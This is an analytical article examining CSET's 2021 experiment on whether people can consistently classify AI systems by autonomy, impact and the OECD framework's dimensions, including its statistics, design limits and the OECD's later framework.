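# "Classifying AI Systems": CSET's 2021 test of whether people can apply AI policy categories

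## Why the brief tested classification, and the four frameworks it compared

In November 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Classifying AI Systems*, a data brief by Catherine Aiken, CSET's director of data science and research. The brief (Aiken, 2021) reports an experiment in which 361 people in the United States each used one of four schemes to sort AI systems into categories from short descriptions. With the two best schemes, at least 65 percent of respondents gave the same answer on about half of the points they judged, more than double the share that reached this level of agreement with the weakest scheme. Respondents agreed far more often about how much a system could affect people than about how independently it acts.

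The experiment matters because many AI rules apply only to some systems. A government might require a risk assessment for software that screens job applicants but not for software that recommends films. Such a rule works only if different people classify systems the same way. Otherwise, a developer and an inspector could put the same system in different categories and disagree about whether it needs an assessment.

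By 2021, classifying AI systems was a practical problem. The European Commission had just proposed a law that graded AI systems by risk, US agencies were compiling inventories of the AI they used, and Canada's government already had a questionnaire to assess the impact level of automated decision systems. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) describes organisations that cannot list their own AI systems because they have no procedure for deciding what counts as one. It also points out that managers may have reasons to keep a project out of any category that brings extra scrutiny, which is easier when the category is vague.

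The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues policy standards, was drafting its own classification scheme at the time. According to *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a summary of the brief on the OECD's website, CSET's premise was that a scheme is of little use to policymakers or the public unless people can understand it and it leads them to consistent, accurate answers.

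### Classifying systems instead of defining AI

Aiken thought that defining AI, the obvious alternative to classifying systems, was a poor foundation for regulation, because existing definitions vary widely and a universal one may be neither attainable nor desirable. Later surveys also find that definitions vary. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft laws, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) trace legal definitions to four families, which start from a list of human-like abilities, the outputs of a machine, the effect on a decision, or the generality of a model. They assume that no single definition is correct.

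The second and seemingly stronger reason is that even a perfect definition would settle only whether something is AI. A missile-defence system and a program that plays board games would both count as AI, and a regulator would still have to tell them apart.

A classification framework describes every AI system in the same terms. Its designers choose characteristics that matter for policy, called dimensions, and define a few possible answers for each, called levels. For example, autonomy could be a dimension with high, medium and low as its levels.

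All four frameworks that Aiken tested still start from a definition, the OECD's definition of an AI system. The version printed in the brief describes a machine-based system that can influence its environment by producing recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive its environment, turns those perceptions into models, and uses the models to work out options. Participants in the experiment read the OECD's shorter 2019 text, which leaves out perceiving and modelling and specifies that humans define the objectives.

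In November 2023 the OECD's member countries approved a revision of that text, which the OECD (2024) explained in a memorandum the following March. The objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", the outputs include content, and the system "infers" how to produce its outputs. People still disagree about what the definition covers. In the handbook that Cavello and colleagues edited, the machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that rule-based and statistical programs do not infer anything, and gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary on the same revision, describes Deep Blue as a system that reasons about future moves, and counts knowledge-based systems of its kind as AI.

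In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most of the definitions in standards and regulation are based on the OECD's and share its ambiguities, especially about where a model ends and a system begins. The OECD acknowledges in its commentary that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and that people applying the definition in a particular setting may need further criteria to narrow it. Dimensions such as autonomy and impact are criteria of this kind.

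Mökander and colleagues sort the schemes in use into three models. A switch is a yes-or-no test, such as a 2020 definition from the IEEE, an engineering association, under which a system counts if it acts with some autonomy and adapts to its context. A ladder ranks systems by risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five rungs, from applications with negligible potential for harm, which need no special measures, to those with an untenable potential for harm, which the state should wholly or partly ban. A matrix describes each system along several dimensions, and the OECD's framework is their main example.

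"The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix" judges its three models by whether they fit their purpose, are simple enough for non-experts, and will last as technology changes. The switch is simple but coarse. The ladder fits its purpose and ages well, but requires a risk assessment for every system. The matrix is the most informative, but it is the hardest to apply and becomes outdated soonest. These judgments are reasoned from a literature review, without observing users. Aiken's experiment provides some evidence on simplicity because it tested users on four matrices, three small and one large.

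### Where the four frameworks came from

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted a way to classify AI systems in support of its AI strategy, and its Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans worked on one with CSET. Frameworks A, B and C are versions of what they discussed. The OECD had asked a working group of its Network of Experts on AI to develop a framework for general use. Framework D is a version of that group's draft, and the OECD published the finished framework in 2022.

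The DHS and OECD talks were separate, but DHS officials took part in the OECD group, and the OECD draft borrowed dimensions from the DHS discussions. Aiken takes this overlap as a sign that the need for classification is not limited to one agency or country. It also means that the four frameworks are related, so their agreement on what matters (all four include autonomy and impact) is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never met. CSET had contributed to the OECD group for over a year, so it was testing schemes it had helped to shape. It took no government funding for the research.

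The main disagreement in these discussions was over how many dimensions a framework should have. Policymakers could use many facts about a system, but each added dimension makes a framework slower to apply and systems harder to compare, and many technical details are trade secrets. Aiken therefore tested frameworks with two dimensions against one with nine.

### Autonomy and impact in Frameworks A, B and C

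The survey questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, contains the exact wording that respondents saw. In all three short frameworks, autonomy is how far a system works without human involvement, not counting set-up and routine maintenance. The levels correspond as follows.

| What happens in normal operation | Framework A | Framework B | Framework C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system takes in information, decides and acts without a human | High | Significant | Action |
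| The system makes a prediction or recommendation, and a human acts on it | Medium | Some | Decision |
| The system flags information, and a human evaluates it, decides and acts | Low | Minimal | Perception |
| A human has to take part in every process | None | (no such level) | (no such level) |

Impact means the possible consequences of the system's decisions for safety, national security, civil rights and how an organisation works. It has the same three levels in all three frameworks. Impact is high if a decision could kill or injure someone, gravely endanger national security, violate civil rights or seriously disrupt an organisation's core functions. It is medium if the worst outcome is a threat to computer or network security, a loss of livelihood, or disruption that people can contain. It is low if the decision has almost no effect on any of these.

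Frameworks B and C have identical definitions and differ only in their names for the three levels of autonomy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the names. B uses terms such as "significant" and "some", which are points on a scale, and a reader has to remember where the designers drew the line between them. C uses "action", "decision" and "perception", which name the last step that the machine completes by itself. But C's names can also mislead. One system in the experiment recommends whether to grant a loan, and a human then decides. C's definitions classify this as "decision autonomy", although in ordinary English the human makes the decision.

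Framework A differs from B and C in its definitions as well as its labels. Its definitions are longer and combine two ideas. To count as high in autonomy, a system must act without a human, and it must also have a "capability for self-governance" and be able to adapt to uncertainty. A system can meet the first condition without the second. For example, a machine that follows fixed rules may act entirely alone but be unable to adapt. B and C leave out the second condition and classify systems only by who carries out which step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) made a related case for treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so that a developer could deliberately give a very capable agent little freedom to act.

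CSET's questionnaire shows that B and C differed from A in other ways too. Respondents using B or C saw worked examples before they began, including a scanner that checks for radioactive material at ports, which was classed as high impact and acts without a human. They could answer "not an AI system", where A offered only "no autonomy". The instructions also told them to consider errors when judging impact, whether the system acted when it should not or failed to act when it should, and to go by whichever consequence was greater. So if B does better than A, that comparison can't show which change was responsible.

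All three frameworks come with a rubric, a one-page table with autonomy down the side and impact across the top. Each cell describes the systems that belong there, using two sentences in framework A and one in B and C. Half of the people who used A worked without the rubric.

### The nine dimensions of Framework D

Framework D groups its nine dimensions under four headings. CSET chose these nine from a longer OECD draft because their definitions were the most developed when the survey began.

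| Heading | Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Sector | 21 industries from an international standard list |
| Context | Impact | Affects fundamental rights or values; affects individual well-being; no impact |
| Context | Critical activity | Yes; no |
| Context | User | Amateur; trained practitioner without AI expertise; AI expert or developer |
| Input | Data collection | By humans; by automated tools; by both |
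| Input | Data structure | Unstructured; semistructured; structured; complex structured |
| Model | Acquisition of capabilities | From knowledge, such as rules; from data; from data and the system's own experience |
| Output | Task | Recognition; detecting events; forecasting; personalisation; support for conversation; optimisation towards a goal; reasoning with knowledge structures |
| Output | Autonomy | High; medium; low |

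The brief lists a fourth level of autonomy for D, "none", but the questionnaire offered only the three shown here. Respondents could tick more than one task.

The short frameworks, A, B and C, rate impact on a scale of severity. In D, "impact" is closer to the kind of interest at stake, so a system that slightly intrudes on someone's privacy and one that could kill them might both fall under fundamental rights or values. D covers severity partly through a separate question about critical activities, those whose interruption would have serious consequences for citizens' safety or for essential services. Any comparison of D with the others on impact has to allow for this difference.

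### From a category to a rule: AlphaGo Zero

Aiken uses AlphaGo Zero as an example to show what a classification is useful for. AlphaGo Zero is a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and went on to beat professionals. Under Framework A, its autonomy is high because it chooses and makes its moves without a human, and its impact is low because a move affects only the outcome of the game.

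That places AlphaGo Zero in the same cell as a virtual assistant that helps people navigate a website, and far from a missile-defence system, which is high on both dimensions. Aiken then draws a risk profile from the cell. AlphaGo Zero is less risky than any system with higher impact and slightly riskier than one that is low on both dimensions. A regulator could mark it as needing little governance and focus on other systems.

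The conclusion is sensible, but it does not follow from the framework alone. The cell only describes a system that acts without human involvement and whose decisions carry little or no risk. Light regulation follows only if we also assume that regulation should be proportional to possible harm, and that autonomy matters little where the harm is small. Most people would grant this for a board game, but the assumption is easy to overlook. The OECD summary repeats the example, then suggests placing all AI systems on a scale of autonomy to target those that need regulation, which would put AlphaGo Zero at the top despite its low risk.

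If everyone agrees that more autonomy and more impact both call for more oversight, they can rank AlphaGo Zero below the missile system. They still can't rank it against another of the questionnaire's worked examples, a tool that flags personal information in a dataset for a human to check. The tool has the lowest level of autonomy and medium impact, so AlphaGo Zero is higher on autonomy but lower on impact, and someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. Nine of the 36 possible pairs of cells in Framework C's rubric conflict in this way. Frameworks B and C do include a position on this, because their rubrics shade each cell according to a "suggested level of oversight", but the questionnaire leaves open why a cell has its shade and what the oversight would consist of.

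A single cell can also hold systems that call for different rules. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose that a scheme should separate two systems whenever they have different implications for public values such as transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. They argue that existing taxonomies, including the OECD's, fail this test by drawing too few distinctions or too many. If a public agency runs the website assistant, a citizen who acts on a wrong answer needs someone to hold responsible, while a person who loses at Go does not. The test is meant for research on public administration, so a framework that fails it may still be useful to a department that only wants to know which of its systems to look at first.

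The German commission's ladder attaches measures to each level, such as transparency duties on the second, approval before use on the third and a live interface for continuous supervision on the fourth. Mökander and colleagues note that a matrix can work in the same way if its designers specify preventive measures for each combination of levels. Frameworks A to D don't specify such measures. Aiken's survey could test whether people agree on which cell a system belongs in, but not what that cell should require.

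## The experiment on autonomy and impact

CSET ran its survey in two waves on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In September 2020, 182 people used Framework A, and CSET randomly chose which of them would see the rubric. In the second wave, which began in December, it randomly assigned another 179 people to Framework B, C or D. Everyone read an explanation of one framework and then classified systems from descriptions about a paragraph long. People using A, B or C classified five systems, while those using the much longer Framework D classified three.

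All participants had at least a high-school education and held the "Masters" status that Amazon gives to workers with a good record. About 15 percent worked in IT and software, and 13 percent said they were highly familiar with AI. The survey took just under 11 minutes on average. Aiken tested members of the public because she wanted a framework that both they and policymakers could understand. Her results show how people do after a few minutes of reading, and a trained inspector with a full file on each system might do better. People who said they knew more about AI were no more accurate, but general familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for training in a particular framework.

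The brief reports 1,831 classifications, 910 in the first wave and 921 in the second. The first wave's total is exactly five for each of its 182 people. The second wave's total is too high, because its 179 people would have produced only 895 classifications at five each, and the users of D classified fewer than five. Aiken may have included answers from people who did not finish, but the brief doesn't explain the difference.

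Many people gave up partway, most often with Framework D. *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned*, a memo on early results from the second wave posted by the OECD (2021), reports that 48 percent of incomplete responses came from people who quit after reading D, compared with 10 percent for the other frameworks. The people who stayed with D may have been more patient or more capable, which weakens any comparison with D. This should affect the comparison between B and C much less.

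The design allows some comparisons that are much cleaner than others.

| Comparison | Random assignment? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A with the rubric and A without it | Yes | The rubric, and a sentence encouraging people to use it |
| B and C | Yes | The names of the three autonomy levels |
| A and either B or C | No | The wave, many of the example systems, the definitions, the number and names of the autonomy levels, the worked examples, and the option to answer "not an AI system" |

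The summary on the OECD's website describes random assignment to one of the frameworks, but assignment was random only within each wave. Nobody who took part in September could have received framework B or C.

### How much agreement counts as agreement

Aiken reports most results by system dimension, such as the autonomy of AlphaGo Zero. Frameworks B and C have 16 of these, two for each of eight example systems. She calls a classification consistent if at least 65 percent of the people who judged that system dimension chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65 percent chose the experts' level.

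Three to five experts, including CSET researchers and members of the OECD working group, usually classified each system, and CSET merged their answers into one. The experts sometimes disagreed, so Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure. They also came from the organisations that had developed the frameworks, so an answer that matches theirs shows that a respondent understood what the designers meant, which may not be the only fair reading of the definitions. For A, B and C, the two measures give the same results because wherever respondents agreed with each other, they also agreed with the experts.

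Aiken chose 65 percent so that, even with sampling error, she could be fairly confident that more than half of users would give the same answer. In the first wave, roughly 30 people judged each system with the rubric and another 30 without it. In a group that size, a result of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the threshold is barely high enough. Many borderline results also depend on chance. If 60 percent of all potential users would choose a given level, a random sample of 30 would still reach the threshold about three times in ten.

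The same threshold is also harder to reach when people have more levels to choose from, and Framework A has four levels of autonomy while B and C have three. The OECD (2022) adjusted for this in a later survey by requiring more than 75 percent agreement for "high" consistency on questions with two possible answers and more than 65 percent on questions with three.

Even 65 percent allows more disagreement than a regulator might expect. In an invented example, 13 of 20 people classify a system's autonomy as high, 5 as medium and 2 as low. Exactly 65 percent chose high, so the classification counts as consistent. But of the 190 possible pairs of people, only 89 agree (78 on high, 10 on medium and 1 on low), which is 47 percent. A developer and an inspector from this group would be slightly more likely to disagree than to agree.

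Researchers call this share of agreeing pairs intercoder agreement, and an appendix to the brief lists it for Frameworks A, B and C. The highest value is 94 percent, for the impact of Aegis, a missile-defence system, under Frameworks B and C, which means about 97 percent of people must have given the same answer. The lowest is 28 percent, for autonomy under Framework A with the rubric. Two systems had this value, one that spots people and vessels in distress at sea and one that scores the quality of face images.

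Those two results are close to chance. People who choose at random among four equally likely levels agree 25 percent of the time, and with three levels, 33 percent. Aiken's percentages include this chance agreement, so autonomy scores under A can't be compared directly with those under B or C.

### Impact was easier to classify than autonomy

Framework C had the best results of the three short frameworks. Its users gave consistent and accurate answers on 7 of 16 system dimensions (44 percent), with five of eight for impact and two of eight for autonomy. With eight systems, one system changes either score by 12.5 percentage points, so these counts alone would be weak evidence that impact is easier to classify than autonomy.

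User accuracy, the share of one person's answers that match the experts', is a steadier measure because it uses every answer and has no threshold. For example, someone who classifies five systems by autonomy and impact gives ten answers, and scores 60 percent if six match. With Framework C, average user accuracy was 73 percent for impact and 48 percent for autonomy, or 60 percent overall. Across all four frameworks, the average for all answers was 51 percent.

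Users of the other frameworks also classified impact more consistently than autonomy. The OECD found a similar gap in its later survey, which used a longer version of Framework D and different participants. Average agreement was 70 percent on risks to human rights and democratic values and 56 percent on autonomy, with three possible answers to each question. This gap is the best supported of Aiken's findings about the short frameworks, but she overstates it in her executive summary, where she describes users as consistently assigning the accurate impact level. Even with Framework C, they failed to do so for three of the eight systems.

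The results for individual systems suggest that people agreed mainly on obvious cases. Aegis met the threshold on both dimensions in every version of the short frameworks. It fires interceptors at incoming missiles, so it clearly acts by itself and could kill someone. A credit-scoring system, which only users of B, C and D saw, missed the threshold on both dimensions under B and C. A discriminatory loan refusal could be both a financial harm (medium impact) and a civil rights violation (high impact). The instructions required users to go by the greater consequence, but that still meant deciding whether discrimination was a realistic possibility. A regulator is much more likely to need help with a case like this than with a missile interceptor.

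Autonomy has a similar problem. Aiken notes that the systems with consistent autonomy answers tended to be those at the highest level. At lower levels, it is often unclear which action the question is about. The C-CORE system, for example, finds icebergs in satellite images and automatically enters them in a database, which officials use to assess marine safety. Frameworks B and C define autonomy partly by actions that influence "physical or virtual environments". A database is a virtual environment, so on a literal reading the system acts without a human. But a reader who thinks the relevant action is rerouting a ship would say the system only supplies information. Both readings are reasonable, and both definitions allow them. In the survey's comment box, the most common criticism was that the definitions were unclear, followed by requests for more examples.

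### What the rubric did

The rubric test is the cleanest part of the first wave because CSET randomly varied whether people saw the rubric and kept the framework the same. The brief reports 970 answers without the rubric and 850 with it, or 97 and 85 people at ten answers each. Average user accuracy was 43 percent without the rubric and significantly higher with it.

The significance test was one-tailed, at the 95 percent confidence level. This kind of test can show only that the rubric helped, not that it did harm, so a smaller improvement counts as significant. With this many answers, the threshold is about 4 points, compared with nearly 5 for a two-tailed test. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, but each person gave ten. If some people are better at the task than others, the data contain less information than 1,820 independent answers would. The rubric probably helped,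 but the evidence is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

The rubric also seems to have helped more with impact than with autonomy. Eight of the example systems appeared only in the first wave. People with the rubric classified impact consistently and accurately for five of these systems, and people without it did so for three. Neither group classified autonomy consistently and accurately for any of the eight.

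Aiken's questionnaire suggests a simple reason for the improvement. The definitions were on an earlier page, so people without the rubric saw only the names of the levels when they classified a system. The rubric gave people a short version of the definitions as they worked. A plain list of definitions on the same page might have worked just as well as a table, but the experiment did not test that. Still, keeping definitions in view is easy, and anyone who asks people to apply categories should do it.

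### What the names of the levels did

According to the brief's executive summary, Framework C's names for its autonomy levels ("action", "decision" and "perception") produced better results than "high", "medium" and "low". But A is the only short framework that uses "high", "medium" and "low", so that comparison also includes everything else that changed between the waves. The fair test of the names is to compare B with C.

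B and C did equally well on autonomy, each reaching the threshold for two of the eight systems. (The brief states this for C, and its results for individual systems imply it for B.) C's overall advantage over B must therefore come from impact, which the two frameworks define in exactly the same words. Chance is the simpler explanation, since one or two borderline systems can easily cross the threshold, though clearer names for autonomy might conceivably leave people with more attention for the question about impact. User accuracy was also similar for B and C.

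In an appendix, Aiken repeats the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a classification as consistent if more than 50 percent of people chose the same level. The number of consistent autonomy classifications more than doubles for both B and C, to at least five of eight systems in each, and their advantage over A grows. So for B and C, a majority often chose the same level without reaching 65 percent, under both the ordinary names and the descriptive ones.

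Aiken attributes the improvement from A to B and C to the shorter definitions and the removal of the "no autonomy" level. Both explanations are plausible, and A's two-part definition of high autonomy gave people more to disagree about. But people using B and C also had the worked examples and could hover over a term to read its definition, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The OECD's summary is more cautious than the brief and mentions only "some evidence" that descriptive names help, but even that overstates the result, since B and C tied on autonomy.

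The mixture of changes also affects the brief's headline result, that the best frameworks more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate classifications. Aiken and Brian Dunn explain on their interactive website that this result compares C and D with Framework A *without* the rubric. Part of C's lead may therefore come from the rubric, which every user of C had. A designer can reasonably conclude that the changes as a whole improved on the original, but can't tell which of them to copy.

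### Systems that were not AI

CSET also included examples that were not AI systems, to see whether people would notice. The brief counts three of these among the 15 systems in the first wave, but it prints only 14 descriptions and labels only two as non-AI. One is an air traffic control centre, where human operators watch radar and flight information. The other is the Commerce Control List, a US government list of goods and technologies subject to export controls.

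The expected answer for these systems under Framework A was "no autonomy". Accuracy and consistency were low for all three examples. Leaving them out raised the framework's scores only slightly, so they don't explain its weak performance.

The question itself was partly at fault. "No autonomy" and "not AI" mean different things, and Aiken points out in a note that a landmine can be wholly autonomous without being AI. Someone who recognised that the Commerce Control List was not AI still had to choose a level of autonomy and a level of impact for it.

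Frameworks B and C corrected this with a separate "not an AI system" option. People using them also learned in advance that their five examples would include a system that was not AI, which should have made the task easier because they could look for it. An official compiling an inventory of AI systems gets no such hint about how many entries don't belong. Even with the hint, the air traffic control centre missed the threshold on both dimensions with Framework C. Leaving it out raises C's score from 7 of 16 to 7 of 14, or 50 percent.

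### The government officials

Eleven US government employees also took the survey, spread across Frameworks A, B and C. They matched the experts on 58 percent of their answers, compared with 52 percent for the Mechanical Turk workers. With 11 people, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Aiken leaves these results out of her main analysis because the group was so small.

Officials also agreed more often about impact (57 percent of their classifications were consistent) than about autonomy (29 percent). These figures look close to the public's results with Framework C, but only four to six officials judged each system, and groups that small often agree by chance. If four people choose at random among three levels, at least three will choose the same one a third of the time, which would count as consistent. Guesswork alone could therefore produce a figure like 29 percent, though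 the officials may well have understood autonomy better than that. To find out whether officials classify systems more reliably than the public, CSET would have needed a group closer in size to the roughly 30 people who judged each system in each half of the first wave.

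## The test of the OECD framework

Users of Framework D, the version of the OECD's draft that CSET tested, answered nine questions about each system instead of two. They classified seven systems, for a total of 63 system dimensions. According to Aiken's account of the individual dimensions, they classified 32 of these consistently (51 percent) and 30 accurately (48 percent), by the brief's standard of 65 percent agreement.

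| Heading | Dimension | Accurate, of 7 systems | Consistent, of 7 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Sector | 4 | 4 |
| Context | Impact | 4 | 5 |
| Context | Critical activity | 5 | 5 |
| Context | User | 5 | 5 |
| Input | Data collection | 3 | 3 |
| Input | Data structure | 2 | 2 |
| Model | Acquisition of capabilities | 1 | 1 |
| Output | Task | 6 | 6 |
| Output | Autonomy | 0 | 1 |

People could often tell where a system operates and who uses it. They were accurate 18 times out of 28 on the four context dimensions, but only 6 times out of 21 on the three dimensions about data and models. No system was classified accurately on all nine dimensions. AlphaGo Zero had the most accurate classifications, with six, and a tool that scores the quality of face images had the fewest, with two.

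Two of the better results look stronger than they are. Respondents could tick any number of boxes for tasks, and a system counted as a success if enough of them ticked at least one correct task, so anyone who ticked all seven boxes would always have been right. Without the task dimension, D's accuracy falls to 24 of 56, or 43 percent.

The question about critical activities had only two answers, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If the second wave split evenly between its three frameworks, about 26 people judged each system under framework D. If all 26 guessed at random, they would reach 65 percent agreement about one time in six with two answers, but about one time in 400 with three.

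Respondents also leaned towards "yes" on this question. The experts considered four of the seven systems critical, so answering "yes" every time would have matched them on those four. Respondents reliably recognised only AlphaGo Zero as non-critical. Aiken suggests that the public may assume that anything using AI is critical. A simpler explanation is that the definition is broad, since it includes activities whose disruption would harm "broad economic and social prosperity". The experts called credit scoring non-critical, but more respondents called it critical than non-critical. The OECD itself classified a credit-scoring system as critical in a worked example in its finished framework, published in 2022.

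### Comparing Framework D with Framework C

D has the highest consistency score of the four frameworks, 51 percent, but most of that comes from questions that the other frameworks don't include. On autonomy and impact alone, D's users were consistent on 6 of 14 system dimensions (43 percent) and C's users on 7 of 16 (44 percent). D's users twice agreed on an answer that the experts rejected, both times on autonomy or impact, so D's accuracy on those dimensions is 4 of 14 (29 percent), while C's is 44 percent.

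The two frameworks also had slightly different sets of example systems. People classified five systems under every framework, which gives 10 classifications for autonomy and impact. C's users were consistent on 6 of the 10 (60 percent), the best result of any framework, and D's users were consistent on 4. This is the fairest of the comparisons because the systems are the same, but C's lead is only two classifications, and the two frameworks define impact differently.

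So there is no sign that answering seven more questions helped people judge autonomy or impact. But D's users did agree on more facts about the average system, between four and five compared with about one under C. Whether the extra facts are worth the effort depends on which facts they are. A regulator could learn a system's sector or intended users without a framework, by asking the company that deploys it.

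### Caster: were the experts right?

Users of D agreed on the autonomy of only one system, Caster, which predicts harmful drug interactions for medical researchers. Of the people who classified it, 76 percent chose medium autonomy. The experts had chosen low, so the users' answer counted as consistent but inaccurate.

The wording in Aiken's questionnaire favours the users' answer. Under D, a system has medium autonomy if it "provides predictions or recommendations for human action", and low autonomy if it "identifies information for human decision-making". Only the definition of medium autonomy mentions predictions, and respondents read that Caster models chemical reactions to predict drug interactions, and that scientists then evaluate its output to determine the potential for adverse reactions.

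The experts' answer is defensible, because the scientists don't act on Caster's output directly. They study it and decide what it means, which sounds more like "decision-making" than "action". The lowest level in Frameworks B and C would support this reading, because it covers information that requires human evaluation, but D's users never saw that wording. Every prediction is also information that someone can use to make a decision, so any system that fits D's medium level fits its low level too. The questionnaire has no rule for choosing between them. The natural choice is the level that describes the system more specifically, which here is medium.

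Accepting the users' answer would barely change D's score, since it would still have only one accurate autonomy classification out of seven. The larger problem is that people in this case counted as inaccurate for following the text, when the experts apparently had something else in mind. The same thing may have happened with Caster's impact, where 76 percent again differed from the experts. The brief doesn't give the levels either group chose, but D lists physical safety among fundamental rights, and a missed drug interaction could injure a patient.

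### Faces, icebergs and missing information

Under D, answers varied most for the face-image tool and C-CORE, the iceberg-detection system. Aiken attributes this partly to their descriptions, which did not name a specific use.

Respondents read that the face-image tool scores the quality of a digital face image, and that developers of facial recognition use the score to judge whether an image is reliable. The experts placed the tool in professional, scientific and technical activities, while respondents spread their answers over several sectors, including information and communication and public administration. All of these are reasonable guesses, because a passport office or a phone company could use such a tool and the description doesn't rule out either.

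A fuller description of a system would not always settle which sector it belongs to. In a January 2021 memo to the OECD, CSET asked whether the sector should be that of the task or that of the organisation. Software that a retailer uses to screen job applicants, for example, could fall under retail or administrative services. CSET also raised the case of a self-driving public shuttle, which could fall under transport, public administration or recreation. Respondents could choose only one sector, and for cases like these the framework needs a rule for choosing it as well as more facts about the system.

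Sixty-four percent of respondents said that the face-image tool could affect fundamental rights. Aiken thinks that public debate about facial recognition may have influenced them, since the description presented the score only as a way to refine the technology. That is plausible, but respondents also had to guess how the score would be used, because the description gave no use case. A quality score that helps a developer discard blurred photographs is harmless, but if it decides whose photograph a border gate accepts, errors that fall mainly on one ethnic group would be discrimination. The brief elsewhere describes agreement on this system's impact as far below the threshold, although 64 percent is only one point short of it.

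C-CORE shows a different gap. D's users, unlike those of B and C, were not told to consider the harm a system's errors could cause. Aiken describes C-CORE as posing minimal risk to individual rights, which is true if it works properly, but people could drown if it misses an iceberg on a shipping route. The experts classified C-CORE as performing a critical activity, which D defines partly by the consequences for safety. A user who applied the same reasoning to the impact question would have disagreed with the experts' answer to it.

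Aiken concludes that classifying a system's technical characteristics takes more information than is usually public. The results for how a system acquires its capabilities support this. Users successfully classified only AlphaGo Zero, whose description explicitly states that it learned from the rules of Go and from playing against itself. The description of Aegis, the missile-defence system, has no information on how it was built. For most systems, 50 to 60 percent of users still chose the experts' answer, probably by inferring it from the text or from general knowledge.

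The results are less clear-cut for data structure, where answers for three of the seven systems were no better than random. The categories may have caused this as much as the descriptions did. The questionnaire lists video as unstructured data, but defines semistructured data as unstructured data with structured information attached, such as a photograph with its time and place. Footage from a search-and-rescue aircraft could fit either category, and a longer description might not help. To separate the two causes, CSET would have needed to give some respondents short descriptions and others full ones. CSET did start looking for better sources of information, and by the time of the brief its annotators had used news reports about AI incidents to classify more than 100 further systems along D's dimensions. Aiken does not report how often the annotators agreed.

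### What CSET told the OECD in January 2021

The January memo covers the first 114 classifications made with D, three each from 38 people, and explains how CSET cut the OECD's draft down to nine dimensions. CSET left out the origin and scale of a system's data because explaining them took too much jargon and a short description of a system was unlikely to contain the answer. It left out data quality because the draft had no fixed answers to choose from. It also dropped the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning because this overlapped with the question about data structure. That distinction depends on whether the training data carry labels.

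D's 51 percent therefore covers only the part of the draft that CSET considered easiest to answer. A survey on the whole draft would probably have produced a lower score.

The OECD memo also reports that, of the people who read a framework's instructions and then left without completing any classifications, 76 percent had been reading D. If equal numbers started with each framework, about six times as many people left at this stage after reading D as after reading B or C.

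This could raise D's scores without making the framework any clearer. In an invented example, 100 people start, of whom 60 understand the instructions well and 40 struggle. For some system dimension, 42 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 would give the experts' answer. If everyone finishes, 58 percent are right and the classification fails. If 30 of the struggling people quit, and 4 of the 10 who stay give the experts' answer, then 46 of the remaining 70 are right, or 66 percent, and the classification passes.

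Nobody knows whether the people who left D would have done worse than those who stayed. Some may have left because they thought the pay was too low. Fatigue may also have lowered D's scores, since D required answers to 27 questions for three systems, while B and C required 10 for five. The dropout is still informative, because an official who has to complete a form can't quit as an online worker can, and may rush through it instead.

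A more basic difficulty was deciding what to classify. The memo asks where a system ends and its context begins, and whether two similar systems from different developers count as one. It raises the same problem for data collection, since the input to a search engine could be the words a person types or all the pages the engine searches. People who draw the boundary in different places will answer differently even if they agree on the facts.

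The memo lists autonomy among the dimensions that people classified well, with a majority choosing the accurate level for all but two systems. This is surprising because, in the final results, D's users did not classify autonomy accurately for any system.

The different thresholds explain part of this discrepancy, since the memo counts a majority and the brief requires 65 percent. But when Aiken lowers her threshold to more than 50 percent, the number of systems with consistent autonomy answers under D rises only from one to three. One of the three is Caster, where the majority disagreed with the experts, so at most two of the seven systems were classified accurately, compared with the five that the memo implies.

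The small sample could explain the rest. With 114 classifications across seven systems, about 16 people had judged each system, so one person's answer could create or remove a majority. If 45 percent of all potential users would choose the accurate level, a group of 16 would still produce a majority for it about one time in four. The memo also lists the system's user among the weakest dimensions, but in the brief it is one of the strongest, with five of seven systems accurate. Early results like these could help CSET find confusing questions, but they were too unstable to rank the dimensions.

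### The framework that the OECD published

The OECD released a longer draft for public consultation in June 2021. One question in the consultation document was whether people could classify systems "consistently & reliably" with the core criteria. Anyone could test this by classifying a system in an online survey.

The OECD reports in the finished framework that its survey received more than 850 responses, of which 151 were complete classifications of one of seven example systems. Respondents came from government, business, civil society and universities, so they probably knew more about AI than CSET's online workers, but they had similar difficulties. They were significantly better at classifying a system's effects on people and its economic setting than its technical features, and often left the technical questions blank or marked them as uncertain. Autonomy was again among the least consistent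 criteria. This suggests that general expertise doesn't solve the problem, though people chose to take part and most did not finish.

The OECD also concludes that specific applications, such as credit scoring, produced more consistent answers than general ones, such as a voice assistant. This fits CSET's experience with missing use cases, but the number of respondents varied widely, with only 7 people classifying C-CORE and 51 classifying a recommendation engine. The OECD calls agreement "medium" if more than half of respondents choose the same answer out of three, and 7 people guessing at random would reach that level about half the time.

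The framework came out in February 2022 with 37 criteria under five headings, which the OECD calls dimensions.

| Heading | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users, people affected, whether they can opt out, human rights, well-being, displacement of workers |
| Economic Context | Sector, business function and model, critical activities, scale, technical maturity |
| Data & Input | Collection, origin, rights, privacy, structure, quality |
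| AI Model | Type of model, how it learns, whether it changes in use, transparency |
| Task & Output | Tasks, autonomy, application area, methods of evaluation |

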